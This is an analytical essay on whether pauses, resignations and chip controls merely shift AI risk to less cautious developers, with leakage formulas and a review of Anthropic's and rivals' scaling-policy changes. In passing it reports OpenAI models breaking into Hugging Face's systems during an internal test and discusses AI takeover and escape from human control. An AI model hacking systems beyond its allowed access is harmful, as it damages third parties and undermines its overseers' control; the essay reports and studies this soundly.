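# When AI safety interventions move risk to less cautious developers

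## What it means for AI risk to move instead of fall

A step that reduces dangerous work at one AI developer can increase it at another. Companies pause training runs, researchers quit in protest, and governments block the sale of advanced chips. Each of these reduces some activity, but how much safer the world becomes also depends on how everyone else responds.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next Claude model for at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons. The company wanted better alignment (the work of making a model behave as its makers intend) and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that store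 what it has learned.

In one hypothetical version of the six weeks, a bank that was waiting for the new model signs with a competitor. Two pretraining engineers with nothing to train take jobs there, and the competitor rents computing time that Anthropic no longer needs. The competitor then trains more while Anthropic trains less. This example is invented, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

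*Displacement*, which is what happens at the competitor, is a rise in risky activity elsewhere caused by an intervention meant to reduce such activity. Anthropic is the *restrained developer* in this example, meaning the developer whose activity the intervention cuts. The competitor is a *receiving developer*, meaning any developer whose activity grows as a result. A developer can be a company, laboratory or country.

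These roles apply to a single episode, so one firm can play both at different times. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If customers had left OpenAI for Anthropic that week, Anthropic would have been the receiving developer. By November the two companies had swapped roles. The definition also allows the receiving developer to be the more careful of the two, in which case the move lowers risk.

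"Risky activity" includes internal testing as well as training and release, so a count of which models each developer trains would miss some of it. For example, in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

*Coverage* is the share of all relevant activity that an intervention restricts. Anthropic's delay restricts one stage of work on one model at one company. A federal statute might restrict every American developer but no Chinese ones. Coverage also depends on what counts as relevant. The six-week stop covers a large share of Anthropic's pretraining but a small share of all the research by which Anthropic improves its models, because the rest of that research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace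 the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and added that the model probably underestimates the setback slightly. Low coverage means that a lot of activity could move outside an intervention's reach, but it doesn't show that any has.

### What each kind of intervention removes

A pause stops one kind of work for a time but leaves nearly everything else in place, including the restrained developer's staff, chips, money and know-how. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of that type stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations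 continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that same summer and had resumed most of this training by the end of August.

Demand moves most easily when a developer pauses, because customers still want the best model they can buy. Nolan described both companies as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers defect to a more capable product. A pause could either increase or reduce staff departures. Engineers may dislike sitting idle, but Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued to Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause.

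When someone resigns or is dismissed, the developer loses that person's skill and memory of how the work is done, but its machines keep running. On September 9, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced their resignation from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Anthropic lost one person's labour, but the announcement also warned the public, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits it with a surge of public attention to AI risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that key staff members publicly endorsed Coxon's view while still working at the company.

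How a departure affects risk depends on the work the person did. When someone who makes models more capable leaves, that work slows until a replacement arrives, but when someone who checks the models leaves, the risky work continues at full speed with fewer people watching it. By August, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, had both recently left the company. Departures like these may reduce caution without reducing risky activity. A company that fires a researcher for reckless experiments ends those experiments internally, but the researcher keeps the skills and can offer them to a less cautious employer.

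A restriction on inputs, usually imposed by an outsider, takes away something a developer needs, such as chips, cloud computing or access to another company's model weights. The developer keeps its staff, budget and plans, so it has a strong reason to look for a substitute. According to earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), developers turn in the short term to smuggled chips, chips that the rules don't control, and rented cloud computing, and later to larger quantities of lower-grade chips. The withheld chips still exist, and their maker can sell them to another buyer. The restricted activity can therefore reappear both at the original developer, through substitutes, and at the new buyer.

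### How activity moves

The plainest route is relocation, where the same people or machines continue the work at another organisation or under another government. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), which examines why organisations never build or later abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for a choice not to develop technology in regions with stricter rules. Such a choice leads to relocation only if the project continues somewhere else. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the argument that it will, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and notes that industry testimony often features founders leaving for the United States or Dubai. The firms that make this prediction would have to comply with the rules, so it needs checking against records of who actually left.

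Risk can also move without anyone relocating, when a rival takes over the customers, money, talent or computing capacity that the intervention has freed, as in the opening example of the bank. Losing a customer to a rival becomes displacement when the revenue pays for a larger training run there, or when serving the customer means wider use of a dangerous model. A rival that saves the money, or spends it on safety testing, has gained from the pause without adding to the risk.

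A rival may also start work because it sees an opening, even if nothing has passed to it from the company that slowed down. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies, those training models at or near the highest current level of capability, are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A company that had given up on catching the leader in this generation might then decide that the attempt is worth the money. A July article in Fortune (2026) made a similar argument, that no single company can credibly slow down on its own because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This kind of displacement is hard to trace because the only thing that has changed is the rival's estimate of its chances.

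The same signal can instead lead rivals to slow down too. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread between companies through hiring. Recruits tell the firms they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and those firms become more interested in it.

Finally, the work may continue in a less visible form. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that when a rule targets one sector or technical feature, risk moves from visible to opaque actors and from centralised to decentralised infrastructure, so that harm seems to fall in the one place where it is measured. Paz offers this as theory, without measurements. Gomes gives some concrete examples. The US Department of Justice broke up a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips under falsified shipping papers between October 2024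 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The survey figure shows that prohibited use continued, but not that the prohibition increased any kind of use. If an activity continued out of sight, the intervention was less effective than it appeared. The ban would have caused displacement if it pushed employees from a monitored tool to an unmonitored one, because use of the unmonitored tool would then have risen as a result.

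Work can also continue unseen inside the restrained developer. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks and this computing power on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause prevented very little. Readers can't tell from Amodei's essay, but evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has begun to work with, could perhaps find out.

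### Growth that would have happened anyway

Each of these routes involves a claim about cause, so it requires a comparison with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. Comparing a rival before and after a pause is not enough. Suppose a rival gained 700 business customers in one month, 1,000 in the next, and 1,300 in the month after that, when a pause had begun. Its monthly gains were already growing by 300 before the pause, so the pause may not have moved any customers.

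Chinese developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were in roughly that position in 2026. An August article in Fortune (2026), published nine days after OpenAI announced its pause, cited a finding by Hugging Face that the largest and most capable open model had come from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of the year. Prices were also low. The Chinese company Z.ai said it would charge $0.15 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that a user feeds into its GLM-5.3-Flash model. These developers had been strong since the winter, and their low prices gave American businesses a reason to switch regardless of any pause. A business's switch to a Chinese model in September could therefore easily be mistaken for displacement. The pause may still have helped these developers, but measuring how much requires an estimate of how they would have done without it.

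The opposite error is to overlook displacement because a rival's activity stayed flat. The rival may still have received displaced work if its activity would otherwise have shrunk.

Shared causes also make it harder to tell how developers respond to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw this as a direct result of an open letter by employees of frontier companies. In their own statements, the companies focused on the security incidents that each had just suffered. If the incidents account for both pauses, Anthropic slowing down in the same weeks as OpenAI is weak evidence of how either company responds to the other.

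### Why the question matters in late 2026

When only one developer can do a certain kind of work, stopping that developer stops the work. AI has not been in this situation for some time. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, called Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. A later pause at Meta would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

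People who want AI development to slow down think about this as much as those who don't. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, says every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the whole field. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic loosened its own commitment to pause, the company's Jared Kaplan cited competitors "blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

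Amodei and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Both treat what Chinese developers would do as central, but Amodei counts it against a pause in AI development, while Lifland sees it as the reason to seek a wider one. Amodei holds that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and prefers to slow the pace through legislation while keeping export controls on China. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

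Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between industry and government. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were each one company's decision about its own work.

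## Calculating whether total risk falls

When one developer cuts back on a risky activity, the change in total risk depends on how much of the activity reappears elsewhere and how dangerous it is there. Suppose an intervention cuts a developer's activity by Q units, such as training runs or hours of chip time. Each unit has a hazard h, the risk it adds. If nobody else reacts, total risk falls by hQ.

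Now suppose a rival expands. The *leakage rate*, written L, is the activity that reappears elsewhere as a share of what the intervention cut, so the rival adds LQ units. The *relative hazard*, k, is the risk per unit at the receiving developer divided by the risk per unit at the restrained one. Each of the rival's new units therefore carries a hazard of kh, and the *net effect*, meaning the change in total risk, is

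−hQ + (LQ × kh) = −hQ(1 − Lk)

A negative result means that risk has fallen. The intervention helps only if L times k is below 1.

Suppose the rival is three times as dangerous per unit, so k = 3. At L = 0.3, the rival adds back 90% of the risk that the cut removed, so only a tenth of the reduction remains. At L = 0.4, it adds back 120%, so total risk is higher than it would have been without the intervention. These values, and all figures for imaginary developers in the rest of the calculation, are illustrative.

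L and k each depend on the unit of activity, but their product doesn't. Suppose the restrained developer gives up ten training runs on 1,000 chips each, and a rival adds six runs on 500 chips each. L is 0.6 if an analyst counts runs and 0.3 if the analyst counts chips. If each of the rival's runs is 1.5 times as risky as one of the runs it replaces, k is 1.5 per run and 3 per chip. Lk is 0.9 either way, because it is the risk the rival adds divided by the risk the restrained developer removes. The product will be wrong if an analyst takes L from a source that uses chips and k from one that uses runs.

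Economists already use this calculation for carbon emissions, where a tax in one region can send business to dirtier factories in another. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the fall inside them. That ratio corresponds to Lk, since it already reflects how dirty the outside producers are. *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III*, a UK government report, uses "output leakage" for production that moves and "carbon leakage" for emissions that move. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) derives that, if the regulated firms don't clean up their production, carbon leakage equals output leakage times the outsiders' emissions per unit of output relative to the insiders'. Global emissions rise when carbon leakage exceeds 1.

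### Which rival grows, and which slows down

The formula should use the k of the developers who expand. Fowlie and Reguant argue similarly about foreign factories in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*. Policymakers need the emissions rate of the producers who would scale up, and a sector-wide average can mislead. If several developers expand, each one's share of the leakage is multiplied by its own k, and the results are added. If a fifth of the lost activity goes to a company as careful as the restrained one (k = 1) and a tenth goes to a company seven times as dangerous (k = 7), the total is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The leakage therefore cancels 90% of the risk reduction, even though most of the displaced activity went to the careful company.

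Fowlie and Reguant also warn that the policy itself can change the outsiders' emissions rate. The same could happen in AI if a rival, hurrying to exploit an opening, cut back its testing on everything it does, including work it would have done anyway. The formula counts only the new units, so it would understate the damage unless it had a separate term for that work.

Other developers may instead do less. The *spread of restraint*, s, is the fall in others' activity that the intervention causes, per unit cut at the restrained developer. It works against leakage, and the net effect becomes

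−hQ(1 − k(L − s))

With k = 3, L = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the part in brackets is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, so four tenths of the gain survives, up from one tenth in the earlier case. The effect is large because each unit of restraint at the more dangerous developers removes three times as much risk as a unit at the more cautious ones.

That result assumes the same k for developers who slow down and those who speed up. This is optimistic, because the companies most likely to copy a careful company may be careful themselves. If k is 1 for the developers who slow down and 3 for those who speed up, the calculation becomes 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2, half the previous benefit. An estimate of s is therefore of little use unless we know which developers' restraint it measures.

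Similarly, cleaner technology can spread to places without a carbon price, so carbon leakage can be negative. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects modelled leakage rates from about −8% to 90%.

Solving for L gives the leakage rate at which an intervention stops helping. When everyone outside has the same k, that rate is 1/k + s.

| Relative hazard of the other developers (k) | Break-even leakage rate with no spread of restraint | Break-even leakage rate with s = 0.1 |
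|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 110% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |

If other developers pose no more risk per unit of activity than the restrained developer, almost all the activity an intervention cuts can move to them without raising total risk. If they pose ten times as much, the reduction in risk is cancelled when only a tenth of that activity moves.

Pauses like Anthropic's are also supposed to make the developer's remaining work safer, so the calculation needs a term for that improvement. Ritz's formula includes one for the cleaner production that regulated firms adopt. Suppose a developer has 100 units of activity and cuts 20, with k = 3 and L = 0.4. Measured in units of h, the cut removes 20 units of risk and displacement adds 24, so the pause raises total risk by 4. But if the developer uses the pause to improve security and makes its other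 80 units 5% safer, that removes 4, and total risk returns to its original level. When a developer cuts only a small part of its work, making all the rest safer can offset quite a lot of displacement.

### Risks that add up

Adding hazards in this way makes sense when each developer can cause a catastrophe regardless of what happens at the others. If developer A has a 4% chance of causing one over some period, and developer B independently has a 10% chance, the probability that neither does is 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%. The total risk is therefore 13.6%, slightly less than the sum of 14%, which double-counts the case where both cause one.

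If A stops altogether, only B's risk is left, so stopping A reduces total risk unless B's risk rises above 13.6%. For that to happen, B would have to take on nearly all the risk that A gave up. If its hazard per unit of activity stayed the same, B would have to expand its risky activity by about 39%.

The basic rule gives exactly this answer if h measures *cumulative hazard*, the rate of catastrophe added up over time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%. Cumulative hazards can be added even when probabilities can't. A's 4% probability corresponds to a hazard of 0.041 and B's 10% to 0.105. Their sum, 0.146, corresponds to a probability of 13.6%.

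Gan uses this kind of addition for three equal companies racing through a period of very fast AI progress. The starting risk of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One company then almost stops its research into more capable models. The other two respond by reducing the share of their computing power used for this research from 50% to 35%, and total risk falls to 57%. If they had stayed at 50%, the same arithmetic would give about 61%, so their cuts account for about four points of the reduction. A rule that held all three companies to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these figures demonstrate the method and aren't a forecast.

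Accidents during development mostly fit this model, because each company that runs risky tests adds its own chance of a serious accident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, that did nothing to prevent a similar accident at another company.

Misuse fits too, except when the attacker is determined. Every model with weak safeguards gives more people the means to do harm, and a casual misuser who loses access to one may not bother to look for another, but a determined attacker will. If B's model is as capable as A's and easier to misuse, that attacker was probably using B's already, in which case withdrawing A's model changes nothing. If the attacker was using A's, the attack moves to B's, where it may be more likely to succeed.

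The independence assumption may also fail because developers who train models in similar ways could share the same undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case, B's model would cause a catastrophe in every situation in which A's would. Total risk is then 10% with or without A, so stopping A doesn't reduce it, and any growth at B only increases it. Reality could lie anywhere between this and full independence, and the more the developers' failures overlap, the less stopping one of them reduces total risk.

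### Risks that depend on who gets there first

Other risks may turn on a single event, such as the first time anyone builds an AI far more capable than people. Suppose that only the first developer to reach this threshold matters. A has a 60% chance of being first and B has 40%, and the chance of catastrophe is 4% if A is first and 10% if B is. Total risk is

(0.6 × 4%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 6.4%

Now A pauses, and its chance of being first falls to 20%. The total becomes

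(0.2 × 4%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.8%

The pause raised the risk even though B did nothing differently. B trained no extra models and hired nobody, but it became the leading developer when A paused.

This is the basic rule with L fixed at 1. Every point of probability that A loses goes to B, whose relative hazard k is 10/4, or 2.5. Lk is therefore 2.5, so the pause adds risk, as it would for any k above 1. Under independent hazards, a careful developer can usually reduce risk by stopping, even when rivals are reckless. If only the first arrival counts, stopping reduces risk only when the likely new leader is at least as careful, or when the delay itself does some good.

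The new leader may be less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an "alignment tax", meaning that safety testing slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. But this is an argument about incentives, and a developer might also be fast because it has better researchers or more chips.

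The clearest candidates for this kind of risk are takeover by the first superintelligent system and permanent domination by whoever controls it. *Strategic Preemption* treats the race to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, as strictly winner-takes-all, with the first to arrive gaining decisive military, geopolitical and economic dominance. This is a strong assumption, because the winner must be able to stop everyone else, or at least protect the world from what they build. If A arrives first and safely but B gets there six months later, and A can neither stop B nor contain its mistakes, then B's 10% risk is again added to the total and the order of arrival hardly matters.

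*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could fit either model of risk. An AI agent that damages a hospital's computers while pursuing a badly specified goal adds to the total harm, and other agents can add more later. If an AI escapes human control and prevents anyone from building a rival, that one event decides the outcome. So two people who agree on all the probabilities could still disagree about a pause, because one expects many separate disasters and the other expects one decisive transition.

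A third possibility is that risk depends on the most capable system in existence, whoever owns it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, and can only grow as they move further beyond it. The threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve.

Positions in this example are measured in months of full-speed progress. A is at 14, B is at 12, and the safety threshold is at 10 and rises at half speed. If A pauses for two months while B continues, B reaches 14 and the threshold reaches 11, leaving a gap of 3. Without the pause, A would have reached 16, leaving a gap of 5. A pause by the leader can therefore reduce this gap by no more than its lead, unless the follower also slows down. A pause by B alone would not reduce it. Danger remains while A waits, because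 existing systems are still ahead of safety.

### Delay, and what has to happen during it

The time gained by a pause is a separate benefit from any reduction in activity. In the first-to-arrive example, the pause raised risk from 6.4% to 8.8% because B's hazard stayed at 10%. If the extra time lowers B's hazard to 7%, total risk is (0.2 × 4%) + (0.8 × 7%) = 6.4%, the same as before the pause, and if it lowers B's hazard further, the pause reduces total risk.

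If B carries on at its old speed, it reaches the threshold on the same date whether or not A pauses. In the cases where A would have won, the rest of the world gets longer before the first system arrives, but B's system is no safer unless something else changes. That could happen if A used the pause to find and publish safety techniques, if a government introduced testing requirements before B arrived, or if B slowed down a little once A was no longer close behind. If A keeps its safety discoveries to itself, they mostly protect against A's system, which now has only a 20% chance of being first. Cutting A's hazard from 4% to 2% would then take just 0.4 percentage points off the total risk.

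In Gan's model, whether slowing down reduces risk depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. The model includes hazard from having a model of a given capability in use (state hazard) and from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows (step hazard). Slowing down gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the current model. At the racing speed in Gan's main scenario, an extra month reduces later hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and increases it by 0.026 through longer exposure. If safety research produces nothing, every month of delay increases total hazard.

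Cutting activity also delays arrival less than one might expect. In the model, computing power keeps growing while a company holds back, so halving the share devoted to research only moves arrival from 18 months to 22.1. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) raises the related concern that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause and produce a burst of riskier progress when it ends.

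Whether total risk falls depends partly on how much safer more time could make the technology. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under a plan with ten years for safety work and strong international cooperation, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and time doesn't explain the whole difference, because political will and safety spending also vary between the plans. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about his group's own slowdown plan. He sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the world adopts it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

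A delay of a few weeks may provide only a small part of the time needed to reduce hazard to an acceptable level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the final model's hazard without protection is about 57 times the proposed monthly ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. At the rate of learning in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each halving takes about eight months, so reaching the ceiling would take almost four years.

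Delaying a launch eventually stops reducing total risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares a constant background risk of extinction with a launch risk that falls exponentially as safety improves. If b is the background rate, r is the rate of safety improvement and p is the current launch risk, a short extra wait adds risk at a rate of b(1 − p) and removes it at a rate of rp. The two rates are equal when p = b/(b + r), and once launch risk falls below that level, further delay adds more risk than it removes. With a background risk of 1% a year and launch risk falling at 19% a year, a developer should wait until launch risk falls to 5%.

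Displacement changes that answer, because less cautious rivals are part of the background risk a careful developer faces. If a long pause lets those rivals expand until b is 5% a year, the stopping point rises to about 21%. Waiting would then be so hazardous that the careful developer would do best to launch a system four times as dangerous as the one it was willing to launch before.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and includes the deaths that advanced medicine might prevent. His analysis favours short waits when safety progress is either very slow or very fast, because slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting and fast progress brings the gains quickly. He also expects safety work to go fastest in the weeks and months between a dangerous system's creation and its release, when researchers can test the system itself. On that view, a developer that uses up its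 lead on an early pause may have no time left for a later one, when each month of safety work would achieve more.

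## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A careful developer can use the same arithmetic as a reason never to stop. If rivals would take over its work and do it more dangerously, carrying on looks like the safer choice. The full argument has four premises:

1. If we stop, others will do most of the work we would have done.
2. They are less careful than we are.
3. Our stopping won't slow them down or make them more careful.
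4. By staying at the frontier, we can lower total risk.

The first three premises mean that the leakage rate L is high, the relative hazard k is above 1, and the spread of restraint s is close to zero. The last premise is that carrying on has a benefit, such as safety research that requires the newest models.

Each premise needs different evidence. What happened after research moratoria, chip controls and staff departures shows how often others pick up abandoned work. The safety practices and incident records of the developers who gain help show whether they are less careful, and rivals' conduct after a pause shows whether restraint spreads. Evidence that staying at the frontier has benefits would include safety methods that rivals adopted from the developer and laws that it helped to pass.

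"Someone else will do it anyway" can mean that a rival will take on extra work because we stopped, which is displacement. It can also mean that a rival is already doing the same work and will finish it whatever we do. In the second case, stopping still removes the risk of accidents in our own tests, but it achieves very little if the danger comes from the first superintelligent system and a rival will build one a month after we would have.

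### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic wrote this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. The policy, which dates from September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

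The promise worked through capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon. A model that crossed it needed protections, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft of its weights. If Anthropic couldn't provide these immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

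In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

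Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributed the change to a collective action problem, meaning that no company could secure the result alone. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The passage contains most of the four-premise argument, but Anthropic simply assumed that a pause wouldn't change how other developers behave.

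Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

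Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. It now presents stronger measures, such as security against state-level thieves, as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to lower it if rivals lagged, whereas it now starts from a lower level and will go higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

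### When Anthropic would still delay

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. The company's remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. In July Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant.

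Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in this latest version, sets out two situations that require delay:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it will do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
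| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |

Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the argument is about. Carrying on is also the default, because Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information. Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that clear leads will be rare.

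If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are also dangerous, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its safety policy, must both approve it.

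Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can also pause when no rule requires it to. The delays of autumn 2026 appear to be voluntary. Besides putting off pretraining, Anthropic postponed the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson reads the pause as an attempt to nudge other frontier companies into calling for a larger halt. If so, Anthropic is betting that its restraint will influence rivals, contrary to the argument for carrying on.

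Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Someone who fully accepted the four premises might continue even then, because a careless rival would presumably build it anyway.

### The defence and the charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that committing to pause alone was never a good idea. Under the old rules, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a high threshold, it could have been forced into a very costly halt. This put staff under pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he expects the company to find it easier to be honest now that admitting a danger carries no automatic penalty.

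Karnofsky also doubts that one developer pausing alone would alert others to the danger. A developer may go a long time without being able to show that its models are safe or convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that stopped during this period would look alarmist, and its competitors would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. Some companies close behind the frontier would welcome the opportunity. Karnofsky therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

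The sharpest criticism, made by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression, but replies that the company could always revise the policy and that its text included the exception for careless rivals. This is a fair answer about the wording, but it does little for anyone who took a job at Anthropic because people there had said it would stop.

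The loss of trust also makes coordination harder. A company that offers to stop if others do needs them to believe the offer, and they have now seen it withdraw a promise before the promise became hard to keep.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because relying on the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to risk was small. They also value the new public risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

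They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. They are less alarmed than some other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for federal legislation, which include limits on the pace of development, partly meet that requirement.

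### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

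Google DeepMind's version is looser. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, defines danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that a rival already offers might not count.

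OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's old footnote applied when a rival was merely on track to cross a threshold. The difference matters because two companies with clauses like Anthropic's could each lower their safeguards in the expectation that the other would. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but that minimum can fall as the least careful company gets worse.

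### How much the argument has to assume

Under the break-even rule, the first three premises justify continuing the work only if rivals would replace nearly all of it or are far more dangerous.

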